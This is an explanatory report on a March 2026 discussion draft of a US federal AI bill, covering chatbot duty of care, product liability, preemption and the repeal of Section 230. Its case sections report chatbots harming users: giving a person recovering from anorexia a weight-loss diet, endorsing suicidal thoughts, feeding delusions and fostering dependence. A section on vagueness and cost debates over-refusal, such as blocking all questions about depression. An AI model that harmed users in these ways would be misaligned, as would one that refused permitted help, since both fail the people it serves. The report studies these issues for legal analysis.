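# The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act: Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 Discussion Draft

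## What the draft is and the legal terms needed to read it

The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is a proposed United States federal law on artificial intelligence (AI). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, released it as a discussion draft on March 18, 2026. Its full name is The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance (TRUMP) Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across (AMERICA) American Industry (AI) Act. The 291-page draft has 17 parts, known as titles, covering subjects from chatbots, social media and copyright to data centers and the testing of powerful AI systems. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), called it the most comprehensive federal AI legislation proposed to that point.

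Blackburn called for a single federal rulebook in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying it would protect the public and help the country win a global race for AI dominance. She blamed a "patchwork of state laws" for holding back innovation. Her office presented the draft as a way to write into statute President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 on state AI laws (the December order). Her office also promised innovation "without cumbersome regulation", although much of the draft would place new duties on AI companies. Blackburn had outlined the plan three months earlier in *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), without bill text. Two days after the March release, the White House published its own non-binding recommendations.

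### A discussion draft, a bill and a law

A discussion draft is a text that a legislator circulates for comment before any formal procedure begins. It has no legal force and no bill number. For Congress to act on the text, a legislator must introduce it as a bill, which then receives a number and goes to a committee. The bill becomes law if both chambers pass it in identical form and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

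Blackburn had not introduced the act, as the congressional newspaper Roll Call reported in *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*, although the law firm Fox Rothschild told its clients that she had. The draft's first page can mislead readers because it already carries the stock wording that Mrs. Blackburn "introduced the following bill", but the spaces for the bill number and the committee are blank. At a Senate hearing on the day of the release, Blackburn said that the president had asked her to try drafting "just a guideline as to where we start on the discussion".

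### The 17 titles and where they come from

Much of the draft's text comes from earlier bills. Eight titles carry those bills' names, and Roll Call traced two more to bills by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Democrats sponsored several of the source bills. When Blackburn reused them, few had reached a markup, the committee session at which members amend a bill and vote on it.

The table shows where each title comes from, who it would bind, and who would enforce it. A dash in the third column means neither the draft nor Roll Call names a source. R and D stand for Republican and Democrat, and FTC stands for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

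| Title | Subject | Earlier bill and sponsor | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Duty of care for AI chatbots | — | Developers of AI chatbots | FTC; state attorneys general |
| II | Quarterly reports on AI and jobs | Hawley (R) bill of November 2025 | Public companies, federal agencies, some private companies | Secretary of Labor or any other person, by suit |
| III | Repeal of Section 230 | Sunset Section 230 Act, Graham (R) | No new duty; online services lose a liability shield | None; courts would hear suits under other laws |
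| IV | Online safety for minors; choice of algorithm | Kids Online Safety Act, Blackburn (R) | Platforms, games, messaging apps and streaming services that minors are likely to use; platforms with personalized ranking | FTC; state attorneys general for some duties |
| V | Age checks for chatbots; ban on AI companions for minors | GUARD Act, Hawley (R) | Anyone who offers an AI chatbot in the US | US Attorney General; state attorneys general |
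| VI | Federal testing of the most powerful AI | Hawley (R) bill on an evaluation program | Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Department of Energy runs the program; fines start at $1 million a day |
| VII | Product liability for AI | AI LEAD Act, Durbin (D) and Hawley (R) | Developers and deployers | US Attorney General; state attorneys general; individuals |
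| VIII | Audits for political bias; ethics training | — | Providers of "high-risk" AI; large AI companies and federal agencies | FTC |
| IX | Voluntary standards, test facilities and prizes | Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act | Mainly federal science agencies | None |
| X | Shared computing and data for researchers | — | National Science Foundation and partner agencies | None |
| XI | Electricity costs of data centers | — | Private owners and operators of data centers of 20 megawatts or more | Secretary of Energy, by withholding federal incentives |
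| XII | Rights in voice and likeness | NO FAKES Act, Coons (D) and Blackburn (R) | Publishers of unauthorized digital replicas, makers of tools for them, online services | Right holders, by suit |
| XIII | Subpoenas for AI training records | TRAIN Act, Welch (D) | Developers of generative AI models | Copyright owners, through a court |
| XIV | Labels on the origin of digital content | Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act, Cantwell (D) | Makers of content tools, large platforms, commercial users of labeled content | FTC; state officials; content owners |
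| XV | Copyright and AI training | — | Anyone who trains AI on copyrighted works without permission | Copyright owners, under existing law |
| XVI | Federal purchases of language models | Executive order of July 2025 | Federal agencies and their vendors | The agencies, through contract terms |
| XVII | State law, severability, effective date | — | Applies to the whole draft | None |

Section 230 is the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for content that others supply. The draft defines an AI chatbot as a service that takes open-ended input and produces new responses that its maker did not fully determine in advance, excluding narrow single-purpose tools. An AI companion is a chatbot whose design encourages simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. A digital replica is a computer-generated, highly realistic imitation of a person's voice or visual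 likeness.

Blackburn's own summary follows a different order. Her office sorts the provisions under "4 Cs", the groups that they should protect:

- **Children:** Titles I, III, IV, V and VII.
- **Creators:** Titles XII to XV.
- **Conservatives:** Titles VIII and XVI.
- **Communities:** Titles II, VI and XI.

Titles IX and X come under a fifth heading, on innovation, and Title XVII has no heading because it contains only general clauses. The headings only loosely describe what the titles would do. For example, Title I would protect chatbot users of every age, and both adults and the parents of children could sue under Title VII. The law firm Alston & Bird instead groups the titles by function, and places Title II's job reports under governance, accountability and liability.

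### Federal law and state law

The US Constitution ranks federal law above state law, so a federal statute can displace state rules. Lawyers call this preemption. In express preemption, the statute names the kind of state law it displaces. Section 1202 of the draft does this for certain state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, such as songs and films. If, a year after enactment, a state created a new right to sue over AI imitations of singers, the section would displace that right, even if a record company could easily obey both laws. The section would spare state claims that existed before enactment, and state statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas.

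Conflict preemption is narrower and displaces a state rule only where that rule conflicts with federal law, most plainly when nobody can obey both. Courts apply this doctrine even where a statute doesn't mention it, but Titles IV and VII include it explicitly. Title IV, for instance, would require platforms to let parents view a minor's privacy settings. It would therefore displace a state law that forbade platforms to show parents those settings, but not a state law on phones in classrooms.

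A federal rule can also be a minimum, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Title V would make chatbots tell users every 30 minutes that they are talking to an AI system. It would leave in force any state law that is at least as protective of users, so a state could require the notice every ten minutes. If the 30-minute rule were a ceiling, federal law would override the state requirement, even though a company could comply with both by giving the notice more often.

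A savings clause states which other laws a statute leaves in force. Under the broadest one in the draft, section 1701, nothing in the act would preempt "any generally applicable law", including common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. A state's ordinary fraud law, for example, is generally applicable because it covers dishonest sellers whether or not they use AI.

### Duties, developers and deployers

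A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. It does not require a perfect product. Under Title I, a chatbot developer would have to guard against a harm if a reasonable person would agree that the developer could have foreseen it and that the chatbot's design, development or operation contributed to it. For example, if a developer's own tests show that its chatbot praises users for skipping meals, and the developer releases it unchanged, an eating disorder that a user then develops is the kind of harm the duty would cover.

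Title VII divides responsibility between developers and deployers. A developer designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. A deployer uses or operates one, for itself or for others. If a software company builds a language model and a bank uses it to answer customers, the software company is the developer and the bank is the deployer. But if the bank, without the software company's approval, rebuilt the model to decide who gets a loan, the bank could be liable as though it were the developer.

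### Three routes to enforcement

Federal law already forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce, and the FTC enforces that ban. Titles I, IV, VIII and XIV would treat a violation of their own rules as a violation of an FTC rule against such practices. For example, if a large platform stripped the origin labels from photographs that its users uploaded, which Title XIV forbids, the FTC would need to prove the stripping, but not that it had misled or injured anyone. The agency could also seek civil penalties for a knowing first offense, which it generally cannot do under the existing ban alone.

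State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, could sue on behalf of their residents. Under Title I, for example, Tennessee's attorney general could sue a chatbot developer in federal or state court for an order to stop the violation and for damages to compensate the Tennesseans it harmed. The state would normally have to notify the FTC first, and it could not sue a company while an FTC case against that company over the same violation was pending. These powers vary by title. Under Title V, states could seek court orders but not damages, and under Title IV, they could not sue over the title's central duty of care.

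A private right to sue lets injured people go to court without waiting for an official. Title I doesn't include one, so the user with the eating disorder could complain to the FTC or a state attorney general but could not sue under that title. Title VII gives individuals this right, so the same user could sue under it and try to prove that the developer's careless design caused the injury. Unusually, Title II lets any person sue a company that fails to file its job report, but the penalty of up to $1 million goes to the Treasury.

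### Words that change meaning

Because the draft joins many earlier bills, the same word can mean different things in different titles. "Covered entity" has four definitions in the text:

- In the general definitions, it is a person or body, including a federal agency, that develops, deploys or operates AI and meets a size threshold. The FTC would set the thresholds; the text suggests annual revenue above $500 million or the data of more than a million people a year.
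- In Title II, it is a public company, a federal agency or a private company that the Labor Department selects. It need not develop AI.
- In Title V, it is anyone who makes an AI chatbot available to people in the United States, whatever their size.
- In Title XI, it is a private company that runs a large data center or plans to do so within five years.

A three-person startup with a companion app would probably fall outside the general definition and so avoid the ethics training that Title VIII requires. It would still have to check the age of every user under Title V.

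The definition of "minor" also varies, covering people under 17 in Title IV and under 18 in Title V. A 17-year-old would therefore lack Title IV's safeguards on social media but could not use an AI companion under Title V.

Other inconsistencies are drafting gaps. Title I does not define "developer", and the definition in Title VII applies only within Title VII. Title I's clause on state lawsuits refers to violations by a "covered platform", a term that is defined in the Kids Online Safety Act text of Title IV but not in Title I. A company could therefore argue that states have no power to sue chatbot developers. Title IV also disclaims any change to Section 230, which Title III repeals. The section-by-section summary from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office obscures some of these details. For example, it describes Title I as a duty on "AI developers", while the text covers only chatbot developers.

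### When the rules would start

The general effective date is 180 days after enactment. If the president signed the act on January 1, 2027, most of it would take effect on June 30, 2027. On that day, Title V would require companies to freeze every existing chatbot account until its holder passed an age check.

Several provisions have their own effective dates. On the same assumption, copyright owners could request training records under Title XIII immediately. The right to switch off personalized ranking would begin after one year, on January 1, 2028, and the other online safety rules for minors after 18 months, on July 1, 2028. Section 230 would remain in force until January 1, 2029, two years after signature. Toolmakers would also have two years before they had to offer origin labels under Title XIV, but the title's ban on removing labels has no separate date and would take effect with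 most of the act. Two agencies would have to act within 90 days of enactment, before the general effective date. Section 603 requires the Energy Department to set up its testing program, and section 911 requires the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement and standards agency, to establish a Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation.

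## Duty of care and product liability for AI developers

Two titles of Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* would make AI companies legally responsible for harm their systems cause. Title I would give chatbot developers a duty of care, which only officials could enforce. Title VII, the AI LEAD Act, would let injured people sue over any AI system.

Titles I and VII draw on two older ideas from injury law, negligence and strict liability. People are negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would and someone gets hurt as a result. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product is liable for the injuries it causes, however careful the maker was. For example, if a defective soda bottle explodes in a customer's hand, the bottler can be strictly liable even if it inspected the glass with reasonable care. Title I uses only a standard of reasonable care, while Title VII uses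 both negligence and strict liability.

### The duty on chatbot developers

The duty of care in Title I depends on whether the developer could have foreseen a harm and whether the chatbot contributed to it. Contribution is a fairly low standard. Suppose a teenager's depression worsens over months of late-night talks with a chatbot that discourages him from logging off. The chatbot could be a contributing factor even if school and family also played a part.

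Title I does not define harm, so the word could include lost money as well as injury. The duty protects only users, so if a chatbot fed a man's delusions and he attacked his mother, it would cover his decline but not her injuries. The draft also refers to harms that "were reasonably foreseeable", and a company could argue from the past tense that the FTC must wait until somebody is hurt. The FTC could answer that a duty to "prevent" harm has to apply earlier.

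The FTC would have to write rules on "minimum reasonable safeguards", but Title I sets no deadline for them and does not list what they should contain. The duty of care would begin on schedule even if the rules were not ready. There is also no safe harbor, a clause protecting companies that follow a set procedure. If the FTC required chatbots to show a crisis line whenever a user mentions suicide, a developer could follow that rule and still break the duty, for instance if its chatbot went on to discuss methods.

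If a state sued, the FTC could join the case, move it to federal court and appeal the result. A developer might argue that it is not a "covered platform", a term the draft does not define. The state would have a decent answer, because only chatbot developers can violate Title I and the clause on state lawsuits would do very little if it excluded most of them.

The March summary from Senator Blackburn's office, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, refers loosely to "AI developers" in a sentence copied word for word from the office's December *Section-by-Section*, which described a wider plan. That plan also required regular risk assessments of how algorithms, engagement features and data practices contribute to psychological, physical, financial and exploitative harms. The March text drops the assessments. The FTC would most need to prove what each developer had foreseen, and the assessments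 would have given it a written record of that.

### Four ways to hold a developer liable

Title VII covers every AI system, from a chatbot to the software in a self-driving car, and labels each one a "covered product". It has no size threshold, so a student who publishes a model for others to use is a developer, just as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is. A claimant would have to show that one of four things is more likely than not:

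- The developer designed the system negligently.
- The developer negligently failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express warranty.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous.

In each case, the failure must also be a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause direct enough for the law to assign responsibility.

Most of the detail concerns negligent design. The claimant must normally prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the system "not reasonably safe". If a chatbot kept up a romantic role-play while a teenager described plans to kill himself, his parents might propose as the alternative a version that drops the role-play at the first mention of suicide and offers a crisis line. They would have a strong case if a rival already sold such a chatbot,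 or if the developer had tested the change and shelved it to keep users talking. Otherwise they would need experts, and probably the developer's internal records, to show that the change would have worked.

The claimant can skip this step if the design is "manifestly unreasonable". The draft gives no example, but an app built to coach people to starve themselves would presumably qualify, because it could not be made safe without changing its purpose.

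A court could also infer a defect without proof of what went wrong, if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully explain it. The inference is easy if a shop's chatbot answers a question about refunds by urging the customer to drink bleach. It is much harder if a chatbot misjudges a borderline medical symptom that a doctor might also misjudge.

If a system violates a product safety law or regulation, it is automatically considered defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses. Compliance is only evidence in the developer's favor. If courts treated the FTC's chatbot safeguards as safety regulations, a user who could not sue under Title I could still use a violation of those safeguards to prove a defect under Title VII.

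A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the developer knew, or should have foreseen, when the system left its control. That test fits a product that leaves the manufacturer when sold, such as a toaster, better than a chatbot that stays on the company's servers and changes every few weeks. Developers need not warn of open and obvious risks, but the draft presumes that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18. A court might therefore expect an adult to know that chatbots get facts wrong, but require the developer to prove that a 15-year-old user knew it.

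An express warranty is any positive factual statement or promise about the product. If a developer advertises that its legal assistant never invents court cases, and a user loses a lawsuit because it invented one, the user has to show only that the promise was false and caused the loss, not that the developer was careless.

Strict liability applies to a system that was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way. The developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care" and never dealt with the injured person. The draft is less clear about how a claimant would prove the defect. The alternative-design test refers to the paragraph on negligent design but uses the phrase "unreasonably dangerous" from the paragraph on strict liability. Under a literal reading, a claimant could sue in strict liability without proposing a better design. A court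 might instead apply the test to both kinds of claim. Correcting the cross-reference would settle the question, which could decide many cases.

### Who could sue, and for what

Harm under Title VII includes injury, death, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, as well as a "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Traditional product liability mostly leaves purely financial losses to contract law, but under the draft, a freelancer who paid a penalty because of a chatbot's false tax advice could sue over it.

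The clause that creates the right to sue lists only the US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, although the section headings mention harm to a "business or consumer". A company that lost money because of a faulty AI system might therefore have no claim of its own.

Title VII would void terms in a developer's contracts that waive a user's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. That would probably void clauses that force users into private arbitration or ban class actions. The rule would also cover contracts with deployers, so a developer could not make its business customers give up their rights either.

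Claimants would have four years to sue from the day they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. This period would not start before the claimant turned 18, so a girl who learned at 15 that a chatbot had made her ill could sue until she turned 22.

Before offering a system in the United States, a foreign developer would have to name an agent there to receive legal papers. The Attorney General would publish a register of these agents and could ask a court to stop a developer that had not named one. An agent makes it easier to sue the developer but does not guarantee that the developer has money in the country to pay a judgment.

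### When the deployer pays

A deployer that uses a system as its developer intended is normally not liable for the system's defects. It becomes liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system, or if it intentionally misuses the system and the misuse causes the harm. A modification is substantial only if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it and it changes what the system is for or how it works. A change that only reduces risk is not a substantial modification.

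The deployer may also owe everything the developer would have owed if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise impossible to hold to account. The deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer, though a bankrupt developer may be able to repay little. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the court must dismiss the deployer from the case if it asks and has done nothing to become liable itself.

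When both are at fault, each is "jointly and severally liable" for its own portion of the harm. Joint and several liability normally lets a claimant collect the whole sum from whichever defendant can pay, which is hard to reconcile with limiting each one to its own portion. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), told clients only that joint and several liability would apply.

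### A wellness chatbot under both titles

Suppose a company licenses a general language model and turns it into an app that gives advice on sleep, diet and mood. A woman recovering from anorexia asks how to lose weight. The app gives her a 600-calorie diet, and she ends up in the hospital.

Similar cases have been reported. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on the University of Minnesota's law journals site, quotes an account of a health nonprofit whose eating-disorder chatbot told a person with anorexia how to cut calories. The nonprofit shut the chatbot down. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that in October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

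Under Title I, the FTC or a state would first have to show that the wellness app is an AI chatbot. The exclusion for narrow tools would not apply if the app could also chat about films or job interviews, as apps built on general models often can. The FTC or state would then have to identify the developer. The wellness company designed and runs the app, while the model company trained the system that wrote the diet. Title I does not define "developer", so either company might qualify. Both could easily have foreseen that some people who ask for diets have eating disorders.

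The woman herself could sue only under Title VII, and the outcome would depend on who changed the model and whether the model company could be sued.

| What happened | Model company | Wellness company |
|---|---|---|
| The wellness company used the model as the license intended, and the model company can be sued and can pay | Liable if the woman proves any of the four kinds of claim | The court dismisses it on request |
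| The wellness company only added a filter that blocks some diet advice | Same as above | Same as above, because the change only reduces risk |
| Without permission, the wellness company retrained the general model as a weight-loss coach | Not strictly liable if the retraining alone caused the harm | Liable as a developer |
| The license forbids medical use, but the wellness company knowingly sold the app as a treatment for anorexia | Could argue that the misuse, not its design, caused the harm | Liable as a developer if the misuse caused the harm |
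| The wellness company changed nothing, but the model company is bankrupt or beyond the reach of US courts | Pays little or nothing | May owe whatever the model company would have owed |

The wellness company's position may be weaker than it appears in the table. Anyone who produces or owns an AI system counts as a developer, and an AI system can be part of other software. If a court treated the finished app as the wellness company's own AI system, the company would be a developer in every row of the table, and the protections for deployers would not help it.

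Suppose the company remained only a deployer and had falsely advertised that dietitians checked every answer. The woman could not sue it under Title VII over that promise, because the title makes developers, but not deployers, liable for breaking their warranties. She would have to rely on state law or hope that the FTC treated the advertisement as deceptive.

### How courts treat chatbots now

Courts already hear product liability cases against AI developers under state law, and the developers often argue that a chatbot is not a product. This matters because strict product liability does not apply to services. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* that courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product.

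The leading case is Garcia v. Character Technologies. After her 14-year-old son died by suicide, a mother sued Google and the maker of the Character A.I. app, alleging that he had become addicted to the app. On May 21, 2025, a federal court in Florida dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, but let most of the suit proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The law firm Winston & Strawn explained in *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* that the court treated the app as a product when the alleged defect lay in its design rather than its ideas or expression. On this reasoning, a missing age check could be a defect, but the plot of a chatbot's story could not.

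The judge also declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. These rulings came before either side had proved anything. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

Courts had already disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In 2023, one California state court found Facebook more like a service, while a federal court in the state examined each feature separately, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* noted that the court had been unwilling to extend product liability to the platforms. Claimants can therefore win without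 establishing that a service is a product, but they have to prove negligence.

The largest group of chatbot cases is in San Francisco, where the Superior Court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without enough safety testing. The motion to coordinate described eight of the cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The court named the group the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings.

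One of the suits concerns 16-year-old Adam Raine. In its defense, OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. Under Title VII, those referrals could help OpenAI show that it took reasonable care, but they would not defeat a strict liability claim if a court found the product defective and a cause of his death.

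Whom a law protects also matters in the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates blame ChatGPT. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the suit over his death while a state court heard the one over hers. The ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. If Soelberg was the only user, Title I's duty would cover his death but not his mother's. Title VII has no such limit, so both estates could sue under it.

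In October 2026, OpenAI was still arguing that ChatGPT cannot be a product. It made that argument when it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, and it also argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A month earlier, it had argued in one of the shooting cases that it could not have known the gunman's plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

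Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identified the main charge as false claims of safety. The complaints also allege dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and design meant to make users dependent. These suits weaken the argument that states need Title I before they can act, although Title I would give every state the same duty to enforce.

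Title VII defines every AI system as a covered product, so courts would not have to decide whether AI is a product in claims brought under it. It would also go further than the Garcia ruling by counting training data, fine-tuning and even "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design. Title III would remove Section 230 as a defense, but the bill could not remove a First Amendment defense, since a statute cannot override the Constitution.

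### Vagueness, cost and over-caution

The fullest criticism of the chatbot duty is *AI and Kids’ Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. It argues that the duty's vague wording would expose developers to "a minefield of litigation" and draw money away from safety features. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Blackburn replies that nearly every other industry already has such a duty. She gives airlines, coffee pots and theme parks as examples and calls Big Tech "the one exception".

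Both sides overstate their case. Blackburn cites the California verdict against Meta and YouTube in the same article, but a jury can find a company negligent only if it already had a duty of care. Only the FTC and the states could sue under Title I, so a flood of private suits would have to come under Title VII, which ITIF did not discuss. Still, developers would have few precedents for what reasonable care means for a chatbot. The FTC's safeguards would help, but less than a safe harbor would.

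There is also a dispute about whether the usual test for defective design suits AI. The National Law Review article quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. If so, a claimant may struggle to identify the design choice that produced a harmful answer, but can still propose a safeguard without explaining how the model works. In the wellness example, the woman's lawyers could show that a filter for signs of an eating disorder would have stopped the diet plan.

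Cost is a stronger objection for small companies. ITIF warned that services with fewer resources could close or start charging users if they faced new duties of care without Section 230. Title VII makes no allowance for size, and claimants could recover attorney fees, so losing even a small claim could be expensive. Latham & Watkins advised developers and deployers to review their testing, insurance and supplier contracts. A supporter could reply that a company's small size does not reduce the harm to an injured user, and that the draft protects small businesses that only use someone else's system.

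Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, cannot recall a model after release, and the protection for modified systems may not help them. A change is substantial only if the developer did not authorize or anticipate it, yet open licenses usually permit modification. A developer whose license allows any change could therefore remain liable for a version that someone else made dangerous. It could forbid risky uses in the license, but the model would then be less open. If a foreign lab ignored US judgments, a business using its open-weight model could have to pay in its place, which would favor large American suppliers.

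Developers might also make their chatbots too cautious. A developer that blocked every question about depression would avoid some lawsuits, and the people who lost useful answers would be unlikely to sue. ITIF predicted that the platforms' similar duty to minors would lead services to restrict helpful material on suicide, addiction and eating disorders.

The draft partly addresses the concern that liability would lead developers to make chatbots refuse too much. Reasonable care does not require refusing every risky question, and a chatbot that refused everything would hardly be a reasonable alternative design. Refusals can also cause foreseeable harm, for example if a chatbot abruptly ends a conversation with a suicidal user. These arguments are strongest in negligence cases. If courts let claimants use strict liability without proposing an alternative design, developers would have more reason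 to make their chatbots refuse.

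## Repeal of Section 230

Titles I and VII would create new grounds for suing AI companies, and Title III would remove an existing defense by repealing Section 230 two years after enactment. The repeal would affect websites that host other people's posts far more than it would affect chatbots, because Section 230 probably doesn't protect what a chatbot writes.

### Two protections and the cases behind them

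Section 230's best-known clause bars courts from treating an online service, or a user of one, as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a diner falsely writes on a review site that a restaurant poisoned him, the restaurant can sue the diner but not the site, even if the site ignored the restaurant's complaints.

Under another clause, a service is not liable for restricting, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material. The review site can therefore delete an abusive review without having to defend the decision at trial.

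Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 because two New York courts had given online services a reason not to moderate. In Cubby v. CompuServe (1991), a federal court considered a newsletter that an outside contractor had published through CompuServe, an early online service, without CompuServe reviewing it first. The court therefore treated the company like a bookstore, liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamation. In Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy (1995), a brokerage sued over an anonymous post accusing it of fraud. Prodigy screened its message boards for offensive language and enforced content guidelines, and a state court held that this made it a publisher, with greater liability than a bookstore would have.

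Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026) that Congress passed Section 230 to solve a "narrow but critical problem". He thinks the law has enabled a great deal of harm.

Section 230 does not block federal criminal cases, intellectual property claims or some suits over sex trafficking, and it does not cover a company's own conduct. Bereaved parents sued the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed users' speed, saying it encouraged reckless driving. An appeals court rejected the company's Section 230 defense because the claim concerned the app's design, a witness recalled at a Senate hearing on the day Blackburn released her draft (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026).

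Much of Section 230's value to defendants is that it can end weak cases early, before they have to hand over documents and prepare for trial. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that an August 2026 ruling damaged this protection. In California v. Meta, a federal appeals panel held that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. As a result, a platform sued in the Ninth Circuit can't appeal immediately if the trial court rejects its Section 230 defense at the start of the case.

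### What Title III would remove

One sentence in the draft text repeals all of Section 230. The rest of Title III mostly updates other statutes that refer to it, but some of these changes have effects of their own.

Since 2010, American courts have had to refuse to enforce a foreign defamation judgment against an online service unless the judgment is consistent with Section 230. Title III would remove that rule. If an English court ordered an American forum to pay damages over a user's post, the forum could still argue in an American court that the English court lacked jurisdiction, or that the judgment failed the free speech tests that apply to all foreign defamation judgments. Those tests would block many judgments, but perhaps not one over a libel that the forum had knowingly left up.

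Title III would also change two exemptions for hosts, one from record-keeping rules on sexually explicit material and the other from a ban on selling drugs online. Both apply only if the host does not select or alter what users post. They currently specify that deleting a post in line with Section 230 does not count as selection, but Title III would strike those words. A host that deleted most drug advertisements but missed a few could then face the argument that it had selected the ones that remained, much as Prodigy's moderation exposed it to liability in 1995.

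The text comes from the Sunset Section 230 Act, *To repeal section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2025). Senator Lindsey Graham and nine colleagues from both parties, including Blackburn, introduced it on December 17, 2025. They meant its two-year delay as a bargaining tool. Senator Durbin's office quoted Senator Richard Blumenthal telling companies to "negotiate sensible reforms now or lose your absolute immunity forever" in *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025).

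The plan assumes that Congress could agree on a replacement. Title III does not contain one, and the repeal would take effect even if the talks failed. At the March hearing, senators from both parties largely rejected a repeal or sunset, and Lima-Strong saw little or no sign of consensus on a smaller change.

Two days after the sunset bill, Senator Blackburn's office published the December summary of a narrower proposal, which would have kept Section 230 but added a "Bad Samaritan" exception. Platforms would have lost their immunity from civil suits if they purposefully facilitated or solicited content that violates federal criminal law. A marketplace would have lost its protection for inviting dealers to advertise fentanyl, but not for merely failing to notice the advertisements. The March draft would remove protection in both cases.

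The proposal described in the December summary would also have required services to tell users that parental controls are available. Section 230 already requires services to give customers a similar notice when they sign up, and a full repeal would delete that requirement.

Title III has no clause on posts made before the repeal takes effect, so courts would have to decide whether a host is liable for leaving an older libel online afterward. Courts usually presume that new laws do not apply to past conduct, but leaving a post up after a complaint could count as new conduct.

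The repeal also conflicts with section 422(a)(4), the Title IV clause that leaves Section 230 unchanged. The clause made sense when the child safety rules were a separate bill. Most of those rules would start about six months before the repeal, and once the repeal took effect, the clause would refer to a law that no longer existed. A platform might cite the clause as evidence that Congress wanted to keep the immunity in child safety cases. That argument would probably fail against an explicit repeal, but deleting the clause would prevent it.

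### Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own words

*Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) protects a service only from claims over information that comes from "another information content provider". It defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. To decide whether a company is itself a content provider, courts generally ask whether it materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. Correcting a user's spelling would not count, but adding a false accusation would.

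AI companies can argue that Section 230 protects them because the user supplies the prompt and the model learned from text that other people wrote. The statute also covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which sounds a little like what a language model does. A Daily Journal article anticipates the argument that chatbots only "remix" their training data, and contends that it should fail if the false information was never in that data.

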